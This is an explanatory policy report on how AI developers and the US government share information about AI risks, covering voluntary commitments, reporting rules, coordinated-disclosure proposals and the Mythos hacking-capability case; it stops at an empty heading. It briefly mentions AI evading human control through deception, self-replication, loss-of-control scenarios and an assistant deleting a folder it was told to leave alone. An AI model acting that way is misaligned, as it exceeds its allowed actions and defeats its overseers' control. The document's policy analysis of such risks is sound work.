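# Channels Between AI Developers and the US Government for Monitoring AI Risks, and the Role of the US AI Safety Institute

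## What is meant by a channel between AI developers and the government, and why was one proposed?

A channel between AI developers and the US government is a standing arrangement for companies that build advanced AI models and federal agencies that handle public threats to share information with each other about AI risks. It can be a promise to share test results, a legal duty to file reports, an office that takes calls, or an agreement that lets government scientists test a model before its release. The United States has tried several of these since 2023, under two presidents who disagreed about how much the government should involve itself in AI.

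The argument for a channel starts from the fact that the company that trains a model is the first to find out what it can do. Its staff test the model before release, often for months, and afterwards they hold the records of how people use and misuse it. A government agency sees the finished product on the same day as everyone else, unless someone in the company tells it more.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case of this kind. A company uses a new model internally for its own AI research, with no public release to alert outsiders. Some employees find the test results alarming and could usefully inform the government, but they do not know whom to contact there or whether anyone would take them seriously. The later parts of the scenario, in which the company loses control of the system, rest on assumptions that many researchers dispute.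 The need for a government contact does not depend on those assumptions, because an employee with any worrying result needs somewhere to report it.

Developers also lack information that the government has. Intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are trying to break into American firms, and developers mostly do not. In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group urged the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Departments of Defense and Energy to work with developers to keep models from leaking or reconstructing classified information. Developers can hardly do this alone, because engineers without a security clearance have no way of recognising classified information when a model produces it.

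### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the most advanced ones of its day. GPT-4, which many people used through ChatGPT, was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is the text of a set of promises that AI companies made that July. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than those then on sale, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

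A dual-use capability is an ability that serves useful work and could also cause serious harm. Lock-picking is the household version, since the skill that gets a tenant back into a flat also gets a burglar in. Among AI models the usual example is finding flaws in software, which helps whoever repairs the flaw and whoever exploits it. President Biden put a legal definition into the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). A "dual-use foundation model" had broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and uses in many settings. It also performed well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples:

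- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception or concealment.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. The definition was based on the model's underlying capabilities, presumably because safeguards can fail.

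An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Like a driving test, it uses a small sample of behaviour to predict future behaviour, which is informative but sometimes wrong. In red-teaming, a common kind of evaluation, testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did so, or acted outside what its developer allowed. For example, an assistant told to tidy an inbox causes an incident if it starts deleting a folder it was told to leave alone, even if the owner stops it in time. An incident report describes something that has already happened, whereas a report of a dangerous capability is closer to a forecast, so people can reasonably disagree about it.

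An Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, is a membership body through which firms in one sector share threat information with each other and with government. When one bank spots a new fraudulent email, for example, it can warn other banks through an ISAC before the email reaches their customers. A coordinator is the body in a channel that receives reports, checks them and passes them to those who can act, much as an emergency dispatcher works out what has happened and sends a fire engine or an ambulance. Either an ISAC or a government office could serve as the coordinator for AI.

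### What "monitoring" involves

"Monitoring AI risks" covers three jobs that require different knowledge. Suppose a developer finds, halfway through training, that its new model is unusually good at breaking the control software of water-treatment plants. Detecting this is the job of the company's testers, who have access to the model. Judging how serious it is requires knowing things the testers don't, such as how many plants run the software, whether attackers can reach it over the internet, and whether a hostile government already has the same ability. Someone then has to tell the software's maker, who can write a fix, and the plants, which have to install it. All of this has to happen before the ability spreads to people who would use it for an attack.

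An arrangement can do one of these jobs well and still fail. An agency might receive every test result but not act on any of them, or it might have excellent contacts with water companies but never hear about the model.

Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations to the federal government, three of which concern detection. They wanted officials to interview employees of frontier developers regularly, to staff a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and to station auditors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators station resident inspectors at power plants. Resident auditors with privileged access would depend less on cooperation than a hotline, because they may notice things the company would prefer not to disclose. The recommendations also included a unit to help the government judge risks by forecasting dangerous capabilities and alerting national security advisers.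 To improve the government's response, they called for a clearer division of duties among agencies, written plans and regular drills.

### Promises, then a reporting rule

The first attempt at a channel was voluntary. In July 2023, seven companies agreed to eight commitments at the White House. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy group EPIC, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the commitments as a bridge to government action.

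The companies promised to red-team major new models, using both their own staff and outsiders, for biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking ability, and the capacity to control physical systems or copy themselves. They promised much less about passing the results to government, and a company could keep its promise without ever telling an agency about a particular model. The second commitment was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. In practice this meant founding or joining a forum to develop shared standards, which could also help its members exchange information, and engaging with governments, civil society and academics "as appropriate".

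Under the sixth commitment, the companies agreed to publish their safety evaluations for significant new models, but they could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to make public. A confidential channel would exist to carry those findings, but the commitments named no office to receive them. The commitments also did not provide for enforcement. The Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some of the promises called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

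Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, replaced part of this goodwill with a duty. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that gives the president powers over industry for the sake of national defence. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The companies had to report:

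- training under way or planned, with the physical and digital protections around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters, which are enough for a thief to run it), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any test results they already had on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

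The order needed a trigger that was hard to dispute, so Biden's officials chose computing power. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the duty to report covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. At full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general threshold for a model and about 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

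Counting training operations is useful for a warning system because a company knows its computing budget before training begins, so it can report a model before it exists. But the count is a rough guide to a model's abilities. A smaller model trained with better methods could become dangerous without reaching the threshold, and some large models that reach it could be harmless.

The order was also better at collecting information than at passing it on. Biden spread the work of judging AI risks across the government. The Department of Energy had to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure had to assess the dangers in their own sectors every year. Yet the section that created the reporting duty did not tell Commerce where to send an alarming result. The Bureau of Industry and Security,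 the Commerce office that runs export controls, then proposed in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) to write the duty into its regulations on surveys of the industrial base. Companies would have filed every quarter and answered the bureau's questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A quarterly survey can show officials how large the industry has become, but a developer who discovers a dangerous ability the day after filing needs a faster way to report it.

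The bureau published its proposal on 11 September 2024. Donald Trump revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) listed the order among 78 revoked actions, with no separate explanation. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. The revocation did not end the voluntary commitments, since the companies had said they meant to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

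### The Senate's question

While Biden's order was still in force, four senators had raised the possibility of a different kind of channel. Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young made up the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They held nine forums with more than 150 experts in the autumn of 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, and published a 31-page plan for AI legislation on 15 May 2024. In one sentence of the plan, they encouraged Senate committees to explore whether an AI-focused ISAC was needed to serve as "an interface between commercial AI entities and the federal government" and support the monitoring of AI risks.

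That sentence is the whole proposal, and it leaves nearly everything undecided, including whether such a body should exist. The senators did not say which risks it would monitor. Their roadmap covers risks from forged election material to biological weapons, and a body that took reports on all of them would need a very large staff or a strict way of sorting the reports. "Commercial AI entities" might mean five frontier laboratories or every firm that sells a chatbot, and it seems to exclude the university researchers who also find dangerous behaviour in models. The senators also did not say which agency would run the government's side of the interface, or whether information would flow back to the companies.

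They also did not say whether firms would have to take part. ISACs in other sectors generally depend on voluntary members. *Vision into Action*, a response to the roadmap by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for an ISAC with which AI developers would have to share documentation on how they develop and deploy their systems. In practice, that would be more like reporting to a regulator than joining a typical ISAC.

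The senators were similarly uncertain in neighbouring items of the roadmap. They asked committees to work out what circumstances would justify requiring an evaluation before release, but did not name any. They preferred rules based on what a model can do to rules based on its size, but allowed for "proxy metrics" where tests could not yet measure ability directly. They wanted any such regime to protect proprietary information, but did not say how a company could describe a dangerous model to the government without revealing how it was built. They clearly supported funding for the US AI Safety Institute, the small federal body that had begun to build the expertise to read such reports.

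### The federal bodies involved

Several parts of the government have a role in what followed. The institute, founded in 2023 within NIST and renamed in 2025 and again in 2026, tests AI models and works with the companies that make them. Its parent department, Commerce, also controls exports through the Bureau of Industry and Security, so it can compel companies in ways the institute cannot. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, its director also decides which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems defend themselves. The Treasury looks after the security of the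 financial sector, and under the 2026 order it must also form a clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find and fix software flaws. In the White House, the National Security Council coordinates the agencies on security matters, the Office of the National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on technology.

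## What would companies have to report, and how would a warning travel?

A channel between developers and the government could carry anything from a plan for a training run to a record of a customer abusing a model after its release. Some of this information becomes outdated within hours, and some would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The table gives rough estimates for six kinds of information.

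| Kind of information | Who has it first | How quickly it loses value | How dangerous a leak would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | The developer and any outside testers it hires | Over weeks or months, as rivals build similar models | Low for a bare score, high for the methods that brought the ability out |
| Incidents and near misses | The developer, or the customer whose systems the model was using | Within hours if harm is still spreading, though the lessons last for years | Mostly a matter of reputation and lawsuits |
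| Flaws in safeguards | The developer, or the outsider who found the flaw | Within days or weeks, once the developer closes the gap | High until then, because others can copy the trick |
| Observed misuse | The developer, from its usage records | Within hours or days, as attackers change accounts and methods | Moderate, since attackers learn that someone has noticed them and users may lose privacy |
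| Theft or intrusion | The developer, its cloud provider or an intelligence agency | Within hours, because nobody can recall stolen weights | Moderate, since other thieves learn where the defences are weak |
| Plans for large training runs or internal use | The developer's managers | Over months | High commercially, and useful to foreign intelligence services |

A warning about theft needs something like a phone call, because it is most useful while the intruder is still inside the network. A company can use a form to report that it plans to train a large model next spring. The quarterly filings that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have suited training plans but little else in the table.

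The danger of a leak depends mostly on how much detail the report contains. A company can warn officials that its model can help a novice make a known toxin without including the exact prompts that got the model to help, which would show a poisoner how to repeat the result. A careful company would therefore report the finding separately and give the prompts only to the people who have to check it.

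Some of this information may not exist. A developer can watch for misuse only while customers run the model on computers the developer controls. If it publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately and leave no record for the developer to report.

Public collections of incident reports don't fill the gap. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) described the AI Incident Database as holding more than 2,000 reports, all about tangible harm from systems already in use. The database lacked reports of near misses and newly discovered dangers, which are the main material of an early warning.

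### The coordinated-disclosure scheme

In 2024, a group of researchers worked out a detailed plan for an early-warning channel after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They called it coordinated disclosure because they modelled it on the way security researchers report software flaws. Under the plan, finders discover that a model has a dual-use capability, a coordinator collects and sorts their reports, and defenders respond to the danger.

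The finder would usually be the developer, whose staff test the model during training. It could also be an evaluation firm working for the developer, a government tester, or an outside researcher who tried the model after release. Employees who believed their company was withholding a result could go straight to the coordinator. The designers wanted a separate route for these employees, staffed by people who know enough about AI to recognise a serious warning.

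Evidence of a dual-use capability would trigger a report. The designers took their definition from Executive Order 14110, and many of the experts they interviewed complained, unprompted, that such definitions were too vague. Under a vague definition, a company that fears a penalty for not reporting may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while a company that fears losing legal protection for a report outside the rules may report nothing. The designers wanted NIST to settle common thresholds with the developers, but they saw that this would be hard, since one reader might take a "high" danger to mean about ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

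A report would identify the developer and the model and mark how sensitive the information was. It would list the dangerous-capability tests and their results, the safeguards in place or planned, and the computing power used in training. The designers wanted companies to leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques. A rival or a foreign government would value those secrets highly, and the coordinator could do its job without them.

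The coordinator's staff would first check that the finder had put the result in the right category, so that a finding about pathogens did not go to the hacking experts. Then they would rank it. The designers suggested adapting CISA's method for software flaws, which sorts each flaw by what the recipient should do about it, from "track" at the lowest level to "act" at the highest. The ranking of an AI capability would depend on factors such as how many people it could hurt and how easily someone could exploit it. Reports from known developers and experts could carry an electronic signature that moved them up the queue.

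The designers expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, most of them from five to ten companies, and budgeted about $8 million a year for an office of 15 people. Those numbers were guesses based on the assumption that each company would test its models roughly once a quarter.

The coordinator would send a serious report to a standing working group led by an agency chosen for its expertise. The Department of Health and Human Services would lead on biological weapons, Homeland Security on chemical weapons, the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear and radiological weapons, and CISA on hacking. The US AI Safety Institute would join every group to explain the AI. No existing agency was an obvious choice to handle models that act on their own or evade human control, so the coordinator would keep a team for those. If hundreds of lives were at risk, the matter would go to the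 President and the National Security Council.

The working group would then verify the finding and decide what to do. It could ask the developer to guard the weights more closely or hold back the release, and it could have other models of similar size tested for the same ability. Strengthening whatever the ability threatened would take the longest.

The designers illustrated this with an imaginary AI tool for designing viruses. Before its release, academic testers discover that it can produce workable designs unlike any known pathogen. Firms that make DNA to order screen for dangerous requests largely by comparing them with known sequences, so they would miss the new designs. In the story, a military laboratory confirms the finding, the developer restricts who can use the tool, and the DNA firms work with agencies on screening that doesn't depend on resemblance to known sequences. According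 to forecasts in the story, they have six to twelve months before many more people can build a similar tool.

Defenders can use such a period only if attackers do not yet know about the ability or cannot access a model that has it. The scheme is therefore largely about the order in which people find out: first the company, then the coordinator, then the people who must act, and finally the public.

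### How far the comparison with software flaws holds

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately. The maker writes a patch, users get some time to install it, and then the researcher publishes the details. If no patch appears, the researcher normally publishes anyway after a deadline, often 90 days, which gives a slow company a reason to hurry. Sometimes a neutral body passes messages between the parties. The 2024 scheme borrows the private first notice, the neutral go-between, the ranking of reports and the head start for defenders.

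The big difference is that a patch can remove a flaw but can't remove an ability from the world. A developer can train its model to refuse certain requests, restrict who uses it or withdraw it. But another developer working with similar methods will probably reach the same ability, and the cost of doing so falls every year. Reporting an ability therefore mostly gives other people time to prepare.

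The maker of a faulty program can usually repair it alone, but the maker of a model that can attack water plants cannot repair the plants. Thousands of operators may have to act, and each one who learns why could give the secret away. A security researcher can also choose when to make a flaw public, whereas the deadline for protecting against a model's ability is the day a less careful developer catches up, and nobody knows when that will be.

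Checking a report is also harder than it is for software, where the maker can test an attack on a spare machine. To confirm that a model gives correct instructions for making a banned substance, someone may have to make the substance, which may be a crime. Models' abilities also tend to grow gradually. If each new model is only slightly better than the last at designing pathogens, no single result may look alarming enough to report, even though the total change over two years is large. Several experts the designers interviewed raised this problem and wanted defenders to watch for small improvements as well as sudden jumps.

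Unlike a flaw, a model's dangerous ability can also help defenders, so agencies and software makers have a reason to want access to the model as well as a report about it.

### Should rival developers hear the warning?

Kolt and his co-authors, some of them at Google DeepMind, approached reporting more broadly. Besides warning officials of danger, they wanted it to improve safety practices across the industry and help policymakers write better rules. Kolt and colleagues divided reportable information into three groups:

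- development and deployment, including the design of current and planned models, their training data and their intended uses, which companies would report to government only;
- risks and harms, including test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities, which other developers and independent experts would see as well;
- mitigations, such as safeguards, customer screening and security standards, which would go to the same wide audience.

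A developer would receive information from the others only if it contributed its own. This reciprocity would give companies a reason to join and would keep them from collecting competitors' safety lessons without sharing their own.

Their proposal conflicts with coordinated disclosure on two points. One is how much the government should know. Kolt and his co-authors would have companies describe their architecture and training methods to officials, which the designers of coordinated disclosure wanted to keep out of reports. The two groups had different uses in mind. Knowing how companies build their models would help an official draft rules for next year's models, but it wouldn't help one pass on an urgent warning about hacking. A government file on every frontier developer's training methods would also be a valuable target for foreign spies. The shorter list looks better, at least for a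 warning channel.

They also disagree about whether to tell rivals. If one laboratory discovers that a simple change in prompting makes its model much better at hacking, its competitors may have the same problem without knowing it, and they can check their own models faster than any agency could. But they would also learn that the ability is within reach, as would anyone who stole the information from them. Kolt and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by limiting what each report contains. An incident report, for example, would describe the dangerous use but not how the developer had built the model. Companies could also tell only some agencies about a dual-use capability, and could hide their names from other developers. Kolt and colleagues conceded that a reader might guess the company from the tests it ran. This would often be easy because there are so few frontier developers.

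The paper's detailed cybersecurity checklist shows how difficult the sorting is. It lists the results of penetration tests, in which hired attackers look for ways into a company's systems, among the items for other developers and outside experts. Unless someone removed the details first, those results would help a thief about as much as anything else on the list. Some information also fits more than one group. A new technique for making a model obey instructions is a safeguard, but it may also make the model more useful, and the paper does not claim to have a rule for such cases.

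They left open when companies should report. A deadline set a fixed number of days before release is easy to enforce, but it misses models that a company uses only internally. Requiring a report when a model reaches a certain level of ability would cover those models, but that level is harder to define. They also warned that a legal duty to disclose test results might discourage some developers from testing rigorously.

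### Asking researchers directly

Both proposals depend on someone deciding that a result is worth reporting, which Wasil and colleagues said leaves a gap. Executive Order 14110 required companies to share the results of their red-team tests, but they did not have to report something worrying that their researchers noticed during training, outside any formal test.

As a remedy, they proposed that an agency such as the AI Safety Institute or CISA regularly interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps once a month. Officials would ask which new abilities had impressed the researchers most, which ones worried them, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and how seriously its managers took safety. Inspectors in aviation and nuclear power already conduct such interviews.

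Interviews would be most useful for models that a company keeps for its own use, since no customer or outside tester can notice anything odd about those. They can also reveal a trend or a suspicion before anyone has designed a test for it. But a researcher whose manager knows about the meeting may say little, and the interviewer must understand the work well enough to ask good follow-up questions. For these reasons, interviews would work better alongside written reports than in place of them.

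Wasil and colleagues also looked at what happens after a warning reaches the government. A junior official may not know whom to tell, and a senior official may not see why a model that is very good at AI research is a national security matter, since it doesn't resemble a weapon. Wasil and colleagues therefore wanted agencies to agree in advance which abilities would trigger an emergency plan, and to include in their plans the names and contact details of people at the AI companies and their computing providers.

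### What the government has taken up

All three proposals built on the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked. Parts of the proposals have since returned in other forms, notably the Treasury's clearinghouse and the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models, both from Executive Order 14409.

The clearinghouse only partly resembles the 2024 scheme, because it deals with flaws that people and models find in software, while the coordinator would have dealt with the abilities of the models themselves. The NSA's threshold also covers only hacking. Neither measure gives a company a way to report a dangerous biological ability it discovers in its model.

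Government testing, which the designers of coordinated disclosure wanted Congress to fund, has gone further, on a voluntary basis. Developers also now publish system cards, long documents that describe a new model's test results and safeguards and include much of what Kolt and his co-authors listed under risks and mitigations. Attackers can read system cards too, so companies have to leave out details that a confidential report could contain.

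### A real case: Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. The case closely resembles a hypothetical scenario from a proposal for coordinated disclosure written two years earlier. A leading developer discovers during training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, and reports this to the government before release. CISA verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council, and agencies then use the model to find weak points to repair. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve almost nothing.

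Anthropic's testers found flaws serious enough for such a warning. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the company's researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines over a network. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total.

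The model could also turn flaws into exploits, which are working methods of attack. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts with a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 exploits. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model's capacity to join such pieces into a whole attack had worried them most.

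Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for any of this. Carlini and colleagues attributed its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work. A report on the company's training plans would therefore have told officials that a large model was coming, but probably not that it would be this good at breaking into computers. They could learn that only from tests of the finished or nearly finished model.

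#### Who knew, and when

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review to check that it would not damage the company's systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, outside groups, including government organisations, also tested it before the announcement for hacking, weapons, loss-of-control and manipulation risks. Some private partners had been using it for several weeks by the time the public heard of it.

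The secret got out before the planned date. On 26 March, a mistake in Anthropic's publishing system exposed more than 3,000 internal files, some of which revealed that Mythos existed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (Tauschek, 2026). The newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 reported in *Project Glasswing & Claude Mythos Preview* that the leaked drafts included a warning about AI-powered attacks outpacing defenders. Anthropic made its announcement on 7 April.

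It is less clear what federal agencies knew during those weeks. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), mentioned "ongoing discussions" with US officials about what the model could do. *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026), a news digest about the intelligence agencies, said the NSA, CISA and several parts of the Defense Department were fully briefed before the announcement. Forecast International's *Anthropic’s “Mythos” Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* (2026) said senior officials at the institute, by then called CAISI, were briefed too. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quoted Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who confirmed to an interviewer that the company had briefed the administration and said "the government has to know about this stuff".

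These accounts agree that the government had private notice, but they do not establish how early it came. Six weeks passed between the start of wide internal use and the announcement. An agency told in early March, rather than early April, would have had time to run its own tests and plan a response before the announcement.

#### What defenders received

Anthropic gave the model itself to a chosen group, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and all of them could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

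CISA was not in the group. Two weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the agency had received a briefing but had no access to the model, although the NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. This is the clearest departure from the 2024 scheme, in which CISA leads the response to hacking threats and checks the developer's claims for itself. After a briefing, CISA could warn hospitals and power companies of the threat, but it could not use Mythos to search their software for security flaws. Axios could not establish why the agency had moved so slowly, but noted that the administration had spent the past year reducing CISA's capacity.

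The arrangement with the NSA was odd in a different way, because the agency used Anthropic's most powerful model even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". The NSA also both spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, a conflict of interest that the scheme's designers did not explore. A software flaw that nobody else knows about is useful for spying until the software's maker fixes it. Morgan Adamski, who once led the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, warned that officials would have to decide whether to report such flaws or keep them secret, according to *IC Technology & Surveillance*.

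Anthropic decided which companies would get the model and which officials to brief, with no coordinator to choose the recipients or rank the danger. Its choice of partners was reasonable but incomplete. One repair to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs the update, but a company choosing defenders will tend to start with organisations it already works with, and the eleven launch partners included no electricity or water company.

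State officials were further from the source. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from 28 April, came out three weeks after the announcement and dates the model's preview a week too late. The state may have had earlier warnings, but the error suggests that its analysts were working from second-hand information.

#### Secrecy and publicity

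Under the 2024 scheme, defenders need attackers either not to know about the ability or not to have access to a model with it. The March leak had weakened secrecy about the ability, and Anthropic gave it up completely on 7 April, when maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws its researchers had found. Defenders then depended on restricted access, but CSO Online's *CISA last in line for access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that members of a private online group that hunts for unreleased models had got into Mythos.

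There were still good reasons to go public. The model's existence was already known, and software companies outside the programme needed to know to speed up their repairs. Anthropic's researchers also disclosed only that the model could find serious flaws, and withheld the more dangerous details of those that nobody had fixed.

This made their claims hard to check, so Carlini and colleagues used a partial remedy that a permanent channel could copy. For some of the hidden flaws, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but once the team releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the team had the finding in April. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

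#### What happened to the flaws

By 22 May there were results to compare with the imaginary case. Anthropic published them in an update with the same main title as the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Britain's AI Security Institute also confirmed the model's strength, finding that it was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

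Much open-source software, by contrast, depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or about one in seven. That figure understates the eventual total because the usual 90 days had not run out and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they could not keep up, and the company had 827 more confirmed flaws still to disclose.

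The 2024 scheme budgeted for an office that would read up to 1,000 reports a year about the abilities of models. Mythos would have counted as one report, but it exposed thousands of flaws that somebody had to repair. Even if a coordinator had delivered that warning perfectly, the volunteers would still have been overwhelmed. The optimistic ending of the imaginary case depended on quick patching, which was the slowest step in the real one.

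The same figures show why someone other than the finder should check a report's severity rating. By April, professional reviewers had looked at 198 of the model's flaw reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. The May update covered 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 91% of these as real flaws, but only 62% as high or critical. The two results don't contradict each other, because the samples and measures differ, but a coordinator that had relied on the April figure would have prioritized many moderate flaws.

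On 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners, open-source maintainers and the US government, Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It had already warned that other developers would soon have models as capable as Mythos, and that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. On 6 October it opened a larger programme with three levels of access, to which security teams generally could apply.

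## Who should run the channel?

When Anthropic discovered what Mythos could do, it had to decide on its own whom to tell. Four kinds of body could take over that job: an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) run by the industry, like those for banks and hospitals; a government office acting as coordinator; a clearinghouse run jointly by the government and companies; or a private forum of the leading developers. The clearinghouse and the forum already exist in some form. The AI-focused ISAC that senators suggested in 2024 is still a plan, and no federal office does everything a coordinator would do.

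Any such body must meet five requirements. Companies must trust it enough to share information that could embarrass them or cost them money. It must keep that information secure, because a collection of warnings about dangerous models is worth stealing. It needs access to intelligence, since a model's ability to attack one brand of industrial controller is more urgent if a foreign army is studying that brand. It must act quickly. It also needs a way to get the problem fixed, even if only by persuading someone else to do it. The table gives rough ratings.

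| Design | Company trust | Security of the information | Access to intelligence | Speed | Power to get a problem fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-run ISAC | Fairly high, since members set the rules | Falls as membership grows | Some, for staff with security clearances | High for routine alerts | None over members, but they can fix their own systems |
| Government coordinator | Low if its host can also punish companies | High if it uses classified networks | Full | High if agencies have agreed their roles in advance | Some, through agencies that regulate the threatened sector |
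| Clearinghouse | Mixed | Unclear so far | Good, through the NSA | High for sorting reports, low for repairs | It can rank repairs but not order private firms to make them |
| Companies' forum | High among members | Good, with few members and a contract | Little | High between members, uncertain towards government | Members can fix their own models |

### An ISAC run by its members

In a 1998 directive on protecting critical infrastructure, the Clinton administration asked industries to set up ISACs, and the financial sector opened its own the following year. Most ISACs are non-profits. Members choose a board from among themselves and pay yearly dues, which usually rise with the size of the firm. Applicants generally have to show that they belong to the sector and sign an agreement on handling the information they receive. Members mark each item with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol,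 a common code that shows how far the recipient may pass it on.

Funding affects who can take part. The ISAC for state and local governments long offered free membership because the Department of Homeland Security paid for much of its work. The department stopped paying at the end of September 2025, and the ISAC began charging dues. Dues make an ISAC less dependent on the federal government, but they tend to exclude the small water utilities and rural hospitals that most need warnings from others.

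Some information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) are closer to government than they are usually described. The electricity sector's ISAC belongs to NERC, which writes and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid. NERC keeps the ISAC's staff apart from its enforcement staff so that a utility can report a break-in without handing evidence to its regulator. An AI channel could separate its staff from enforcement staff in the same way.

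There is little evidence on how well ISACs work, partly because members keep their exchanges private. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that CISA assess whether the existing mix of central and sector-by-sector sharing was the best one. The question was apparently still unsettled 25 years after Clinton's directive. Agencies, companies and ISACs also use a related federal system to automatically exchange technical signs of an attack. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of signs shared through this system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns.

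An exchange can have many members and still depend on one or two big contributors. An ISAC for AI would have this weakness because half a dozen developers hold most of the information worth sharing. Admitting only those developers would make it much like the forum they already have, but they would have good reason not to share details of a dangerous ability if every firm that sells a chatbot could join.

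Existing ISACs are more useful at the other end of the channel, distributing warnings. They already know whom to contact at a hospital or a power company, and those contacts already read their alerts. Cybersecurity Dive's *ISACs confront AI's promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing* reports that Health-ISAC is looking into using AI to speed up its alerts and daily reports. Health-ISAC's president, Denise Anderson, also chairs the National Council of ISACs, which was considering a working group on AI across all sectors. However, that group would discuss how ISACs can use AI responsibly, which is different from receiving warnings about new models.

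### The AI-ISAC in the Action Plan

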